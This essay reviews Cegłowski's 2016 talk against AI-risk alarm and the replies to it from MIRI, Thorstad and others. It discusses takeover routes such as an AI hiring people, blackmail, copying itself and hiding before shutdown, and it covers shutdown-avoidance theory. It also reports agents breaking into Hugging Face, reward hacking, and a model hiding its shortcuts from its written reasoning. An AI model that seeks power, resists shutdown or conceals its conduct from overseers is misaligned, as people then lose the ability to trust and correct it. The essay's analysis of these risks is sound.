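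Torres came to the comparison with religion from inside the transhumanist movement. They grew up in an evangelical church, left it, and found in transhumanism something to fill "a religion-shaped hole". With that history and their published research on religious stories about the end of the world, they hardly needed Cegłowski to point out the resemblance.

Shared sources explain the similarities between Cegłowski and these critics better than his influence does. Cegłowski and Torres both took the astronomical numbers of future people from Bostrom. Cegłowski quoted a passage in which those people's tears of joy fill the Earth's oceans every second. Critics could also find the comparison with religion in transhumanists' own books, since Goertzel's cosmist manifesto had promised that science would achieve "most of the promises of religions".

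The one documented connection between the two sets of ideas is Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches Cegłowski's work every semester. He also wrote an article about TESCREAL for Prospect magazine, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* recommends. This shows that the same person can find both useful, but not that ideas passed from Cegłowski to Gebru and Torres.

The closest match in content is between Cegłowski's "basket" of deplorable beliefs and the TESCREAL bundle, which both include uploaded minds, resurrection and space colonization. But Cegłowski says the beliefs follow from one another, so anyone who accepts AI risk has to accept the rest. Gebru and Torres say the same people founded, funded and joined the movements that hold these beliefs. Their claim is historical, so others can check it name by name, and it can be true even if many members reject half the beliefs. Brennan's example of an effective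 altruist who worries about AI but has no interest in becoming posthuman therefore contradicts Cegłowski's claim but not theirs.

Cegłowski and Gebru also both worry about the data that AI needs, but on behalf of different people. He was thinking of the public, with microphones in every home, while she talks about artists whose work the companies take and workers who clean up the data. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. One told a reporter that five months of this work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. Both critics complain that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from such things. Gebru gives the example of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who by her account said on CNN that her concerns were minuscule compared to his.

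### Who now compares AI to religion?

Readers associate Cegłowski most with the comparison with religion, but he did not claim to have invented it, and he wrote that people had already called belief in the singularity the "nerd Apocalypse". By 2026 writers could take the theme from several places. Toohey took it from Cegłowski, in a post entirely about his talk. A much longer Religion News Service article relies mainly on Torres, who likens the singularity to the Rapture and the freezing of bodies to resurrection, and on Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who wrote *Tech Agnostic*. Patheos' *TESCREAL* (2026) reached the subject through the theologian Paolo Benanti and the acronym's Wikipedia page. Three articles are a small sample, but they show that the theme no longer depends on Cegłowski, and it may never have.

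People on the other side of the argument also compare fear of AI to religion. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Cegłowski's version of the comparison would suit Andreessen because it is aimed at people who fear AI, but Torres counts Andreessen as a member of the same religion. Torres thinks "doomers", who want to stop, and "accelerationists", who want to go faster, disagree about how to reach the same heaven. Brennan, who lives among the doomers, half agrees and compares the two groups to different kinds of Lutherans, who hate each other more than they hate anyone else.

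### Against alarm, or against building it

Cegłowski differs most from Gebru and Torres in his attitude to AI research itself. They think nobody should be trying to build AGI, and they blame the people who promise utopia as much as those who predict doom. Cegłowski objects to alarm about AI and to its effect on the people who feel it, but he has nothing against studying minds or building clever machines. Near the end of the essay he compares our understanding of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century, when diligent people asked good questions with instruments too crude to answer them. He finds this exciting and expects us to learn a lot.

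Cegłowski also writes as a member of the industry, telling other programmers how "my rich industry" has let everyone down. His proposed fix, only partly a joke, is better science fiction, preferably by Stanisław Lem. Torres is a former believer. Gebru, like Cegłowski, is an insider, but in AI research, and she says the believers' money and influence are preventing her from doing her job.

Cegłowski makes no claim about eugenics either. He comes closest when he quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, on the "predominantly male gang of kids, mostly white" who were building AI, and when he complains that some rationalists call ineffective people "Non Player Characters", like the extras in a video game. Gebru and Torres would probably connect that phrase with eugenicists' ranking of people by intelligence. Cegłowski says only that it is a horrible way to look at the world.

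On extinction, Torres is now closer to Yudkowsky than to Cegłowski. In a Washington Post article reported in Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, Torres argued that a superintelligence could wipe us out. In May 2026 Torres went further and told Religion News Service that any attempt to bring about the TESCREAL utopia will end in human extinction. They said that even the best outcome of the race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". This is partly a dispute about words, because Torres counts the replacement of humans by posthumans as extinction. Torres calls Yudkowsky pro-extinction, but Brennan objects that he is one of the most anti-death people they have ever met. Torres is a tech critic, but it is a mistake to list them with Cegłowski as an AI-risk skeptic, because they also think AI could cause extinction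 in the ordinary sense and that the people building it should stop.

### Doctorow's answer to Bengio

Cory Doctorow has stayed closer to Cegłowski. He does not think that AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so. In April 2026, almost ten years after he recommended the talk on Boing Boing, he described a public debate in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now fears that AI will soon become superhuman. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow compares Bengio's case to Pascal's argument that belief in God is a sensible bet because a believer risks little and might gain eternity. He objects that nobody can say when the bet has been lost. He says the world has spent $1.4 trillion trying to summon this god, and if it fails to appear after another $3 trillion, the believers can always ask for more.

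That is a good question for the people raising the money, but it mostly doesn't apply to Bengio, who wants precautions. Pascal's wager also works however unlikely God is, whereas Doctorow himself describes Bengio as "very certain" about what is coming. The second half of the post is more interesting because Doctorow looks for common ground. He says limited liability corporations are artificial lifeforms that have already escaped our control and captured our governments. Bengio wants AI that is open, auditable and under international public control. Doctorow wants the same for all the software we depend on, and offers to help fight the "evil god" afterwards if it is still coming.

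The post doesn't mention Cegłowski, although Doctorow certainly knew his talk. Gebru and Torres could likewise have known the talk without citing it. But Doctorow was comparing the singularity to a religion before 2016, so the similarity between his argument and Cegłowski's may not come from the talk.

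## How have the essay's arguments stood up to replies and events?

The fullest reply came eleven weeks after the talk, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, dated 13 January 2017, paraphrases and briefly answers eleven of his arguments from the inside view and eleven from the outside view. It praises Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's case well. It ends by listing five beliefs and says that giving up any one of them would make its author much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. In August 2024, the Doom Debates podcast episode *Maciej Ceglowski, Pinboard Founder, Says the Idea of Superintelligence “Eats Smart People”* spent an hour and a half responding to the talk and called it "impressively ahead of its time".

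### Religion and Norman Borlaug

Cegłowski thinks AI risk's resemblance to religion is a reason to distrust it. MIRI objects that people can make this kind of complaint about true claims as easily as false ones. Its example is Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yielding wheat may have saved a billion people from famine. If Borlaug had predicted this as a young man, anyone taking the outside view would have rejected the prediction, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully make it. They would have rejected a crank's prediction for the same reason, so the outside view is no help in distinguishing Borlaug from the crank. MIRI says such mistakes are acceptable when experiments are cheap and soon correct them, but not when a failed experiment could be a catastrophe.

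Suppose a thousand people each announce that they will save a billion lives, and only one of them, Borlaug, is right. Someone who dismisses them all will be wrong only about Borlaug. Now suppose Borlaug has results from wheat field trials, and that such results are 500 times more likely if his prediction is true than if it is false. The probability that he is right rises from one in a thousand to about one in three. The outside view sets the starting probability, and so how much evidence to ask for, but the rest depends on the trial results.

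MIRI accepts that an idea's oddness counts against it at first, but says this matters much less once you have heard the arguments. That assumes you can tell a good argument from an impressive one, which Cegłowski doubted when he cited Scott Alexander on crackpot histories. If very clever people can argue almost as well for false claims as for true ones, hearing a persuasive case should hardly move you. Other people could measure Borlaug's wheat, but MIRI had mostly arguments in 2017, so the outside view probably deserved more weight at the time than MIRI gave it.

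Cegłowski's comparison of AI-risk believers to people in robes at the door deserves less weight now, partly because the believers look different. MIRI had already pointed to established researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could criticize the industry freely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that Hinton and fellow pioneer Yann LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The fear may still be mistaken, but the comparison no longer fits well when the field's best-known scientists are divided over it.

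### Does worrying about extinction distract from present harms?

Cegłowski feared that attention to one danger from AI would distract from others, but MIRI expected it to draw attention to related ones. MIRI gave no more evidence for this than Cegłowski had for his view. It also argued that long-term dangers are probably harder to deal with and so need an earlier start, and that little is lost by starting too soon if they turn out to be easy.

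Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They are mostly philosophers, but Risto Uuk is not a neutral judge because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. They reconstruct the argument from statements by Gebru, a *Nature* editorial and others. In their version, talk of existential risk brings in hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and turns companies' public statements and politicians' bills towards the future. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention from present harms.

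Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but so were executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics, measured by web searches and by funding for organizations that work on it, held steady or grew. Swoboda and colleagues do grant that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might spend its effort on cleaning up training data, which could do nothing to stop a machine from taking over.

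This is decent evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out that concern about present harms would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. It also doesn't quite test Cegłowski's claim, which was that the people who run these systems were distracted. One of those people, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, has since described nearly the reverse. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) complains that commercial and geopolitical rivalries are "drowning out" the question of whether the technology endangers humanity. If he is right, competition is a bigger distraction than superintelligence, and it could easily take attention from present harms as well.

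### A program on a server

Cegłowski used Hawking and his cat to argue that an AI without a body would be weak. MIRI replies that an internet connection is enough, since software can trade stocks, send email, rent computers, copy itself and hire people. If it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on words and abstract ideas and can be paid or blackmailed. On Cegłowski's emu example, MIRI says that repeated encounters favor the cleverer side, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs to using poison and birth control.

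In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR (August 2026) describes in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...". The break-in makes it hard to argue that software is harmless because it has no body.

A more modest form of Cegłowski's argument has held up better. Several scientists argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy could run without them, which would give people many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money in the markets, manipulate people, hack into infrastructure and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. But they infer these abilities mostly from the definition of superintelligence, and skeptics question whether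 anyone will build a machine that fits that definition. An agent that can break into a company's computers is still far from being able to keep a power station running.

### Can AI improve AI?

Cegłowski was right that AI was succeeding through huge amounts of data and relatively simple networks, and he saw more clearly than many people how far that would go. MIRI barely contested the point. Its reply says "That may be true," adds in brackets that it may not be, and argues that the problem deserves work even if superintelligence is far away.

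One reader in the 2026 Hacker News discussion, zarzavat, went further, saying that superintelligence doesn't need self-improvement, only "a ridiculous amount of money". But better methods have mattered too. Another reader, ctoth, pointed out that training GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, cost $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026. Cheaper computing can hardly account for all of that nearly 600-fold drop. A third reader replied that nobody uses GPT-2 any more and that the newest models probably cost billions to train. Both points are right, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling even as the best models get more expensive.

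AI has begun to do its designers' work, so Cegłowski was wrong to conclude from its reliance on data that it had no way to improve itself. By late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing part of their research. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. They all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

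The argument from childhood has also held up badly. Cegłowski thought people might have to babysit a young AI for decades. MIRI replied that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years gets through 100,000 visits, and that Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of its records would therefore have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. Language models have since learned in roughly this way, from what millions of people wrote down, without needing to have the same experiences.

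None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion yet. One of the five beliefs on MIRI's list is that self-improvement can feed on itself, with abilities doubling over a period closer to weeks than to years. Faster research at one company is much weaker than that. The Hacker News reader tim333 suggested that limited computing power might hold the process back, because a model told to build, train and test a hundred improved versions of itself would use up computing power that human researchers might have used better. So Cegłowski seems to have been wrong that AI couldn't help to improve itself, but he may still be right that it won't go from ordinary to godlike over a weekend.

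### Would a clever machine want power?

MIRI draws a different lesson from Cegłowski's idle roommate. It says that humans don't try to maximize anything, so engineers may be able to build AI with limited aims, but that this won't happen by itself. MIRI argues that companies make more money from systems that solve more problems, and that "as much as possible" is easier to write down as a goal than a rule for when to stop. Its response to Cegłowski's argument from Slavic pessimism is similar. It agrees that nobody should try to solve all of ethics at the first attempt, and wants machines with modest tasks that can tolerate their makers' errors.

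The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives skeptics a much better argument than Cegłowski's roommate example. He says that people who cite Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis often treat the claim that power would help with many goals as if it showed that many agents will pursue power. Even if many agents did, he argues, a catastrophe would require them to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. As an example, he says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. His argument is close to Cegłowski's remark that complex minds have complex motivations, though Thorstad doesn't cite him.

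Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which has a reward. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on keeps several others within reach. Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. A simple case, not taken from their paper, has one shutdown state and three others where the agent could choose to stay. If all four rewards differ, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shufflings, so a patient agent would avoid it in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this, and conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

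Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that we can learn much from it about real machines. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. Either this works, and engineers have an easy way to make the machine safe, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case counting states is a bad way to predict its behavior.

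Thorstad's other objection is that the possible shufflings of values are not equally likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would be a robber. With blackmail and murder added to the list, most of the possible shufflings would make him a criminal. He is no likelier to become one, though, because his values were shaped by his upbringing rather than assigned at random. He expects that training won't assign machines' values at random either.

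He is less convincing about what training does achieve. He asked GPT-4o, a model he admits was far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving the right moral reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer when asked, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent will do several hours into a difficult task.

Still, Thorstad shows that the case for extinction depends on much more than capable machines. In the version he works from, by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, powerful AI agents will become feasible and people will have strong incentives to build them, but making them safe will be much harder than making them look good enough to use. Some will then seek power over humans, this will grow until humanity has lost all control, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. The progress of the last ten years mostly supports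 the claims about feasibility and incentives. Someone could accept every new result about what AI can do and still doubt that it will try to take over, so Cegłowski's mistakes about the technology don't prove Bostrom right about extinction.

### Experiments at last

MIRI partly agreed with the "string theory" complaint and called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem". Part of its answer was to ask how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, in order to make ideas precise enough for critics to refute on a whiteboard. It also mentioned researchers who preferred to start from problems in current or near-future systems.

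That second approach soon produced experiments. Thorstad mentions one from 2017, in which an agent earned its reward by reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Google's "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was behaving better than it was.

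The result is a measurement of how training can teach a model to conceal something, and both believers and skeptics can learn from it. A model that hides a shortcut isn't plotting against anyone, though, and the result doesn't show what a far more intelligent machine would do. Now that such measurements exist, Cegłowski's complaint, which was fair in 2016, no longer holds. MIRI hoped that in ten years the work would "just feel like normal research", and much of it now does.

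### Surveillance, power and the people in charge

Cegłowski's warnings about the industry have held up better than his technical arguments. MIRI dismissed his point about data hunger as unrelated to making AI safe, and asked how believing in superintelligence would change anyone's view of ethical data collection. But any company that wants a better product has the incentive he described, whatever it believes about superintelligence. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a statement about the coding tool Grok Build, which kept many users' data by default during its early beta. After complaints, the company turned this off and said it was deleting the data it had kept. The case is small and shows that users can push back, but Cegłowski would have predicted the original default.

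He was also right to worry about who would control the technology. If the best models cost billions to train, few organizations can afford to make them, and those organizations have not been eager to slow down. Swoboda and colleagues report that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023. They also mention a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning the authorities about safety risks.

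MIRI replied to the "AI cosplay" argument that nobody would set the budget for nuclear security by the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. That is a fair point about research budgets, but the temperament of people who control a dangerous technology matters a great deal. Clark describes companies and countries building powerful AI "at breakneck speed" and wonders how to prepare his own mind for "living through the singularity", while his company continues to build powerful AI. He explains this by the lack of a coordinated global slowdown. That may be a good reason for any one company to continue, but a group of people who all fear the same technology could end up building it by reasoning this way.

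### What Cegłowski thinks now

Cegłowski does not appear to have said publicly since 2023 whether he has changed his mind about AI. He has been writing mostly about space. In March 2026 he announced a newsletter of weekly essays on Mars exploration, drawn from five years of notes (Cegłowski, 2026, *new martian writing*).

Two days later, Cegłowski (2026) published *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly*, which objects to NASA's plan to send four astronauts around the moon in a type of capsule whose heat shield had lost large pieces on its previous flight. He sides with a former astronaut, Charles Camarda, who accused the agency of reassuring itself with toy models that had no basis in physics. Cegłowski wanted a test flight without a crew first. He distrusts clever reasoning that nobody has tested, as he did in 2016. But he considered the risk unacceptable even though he thought the astronauts would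 probably land safely. He expects the heat shield's builders to prove that it is safe, whereas he expected people worried about AI to prove that it was dangerous.
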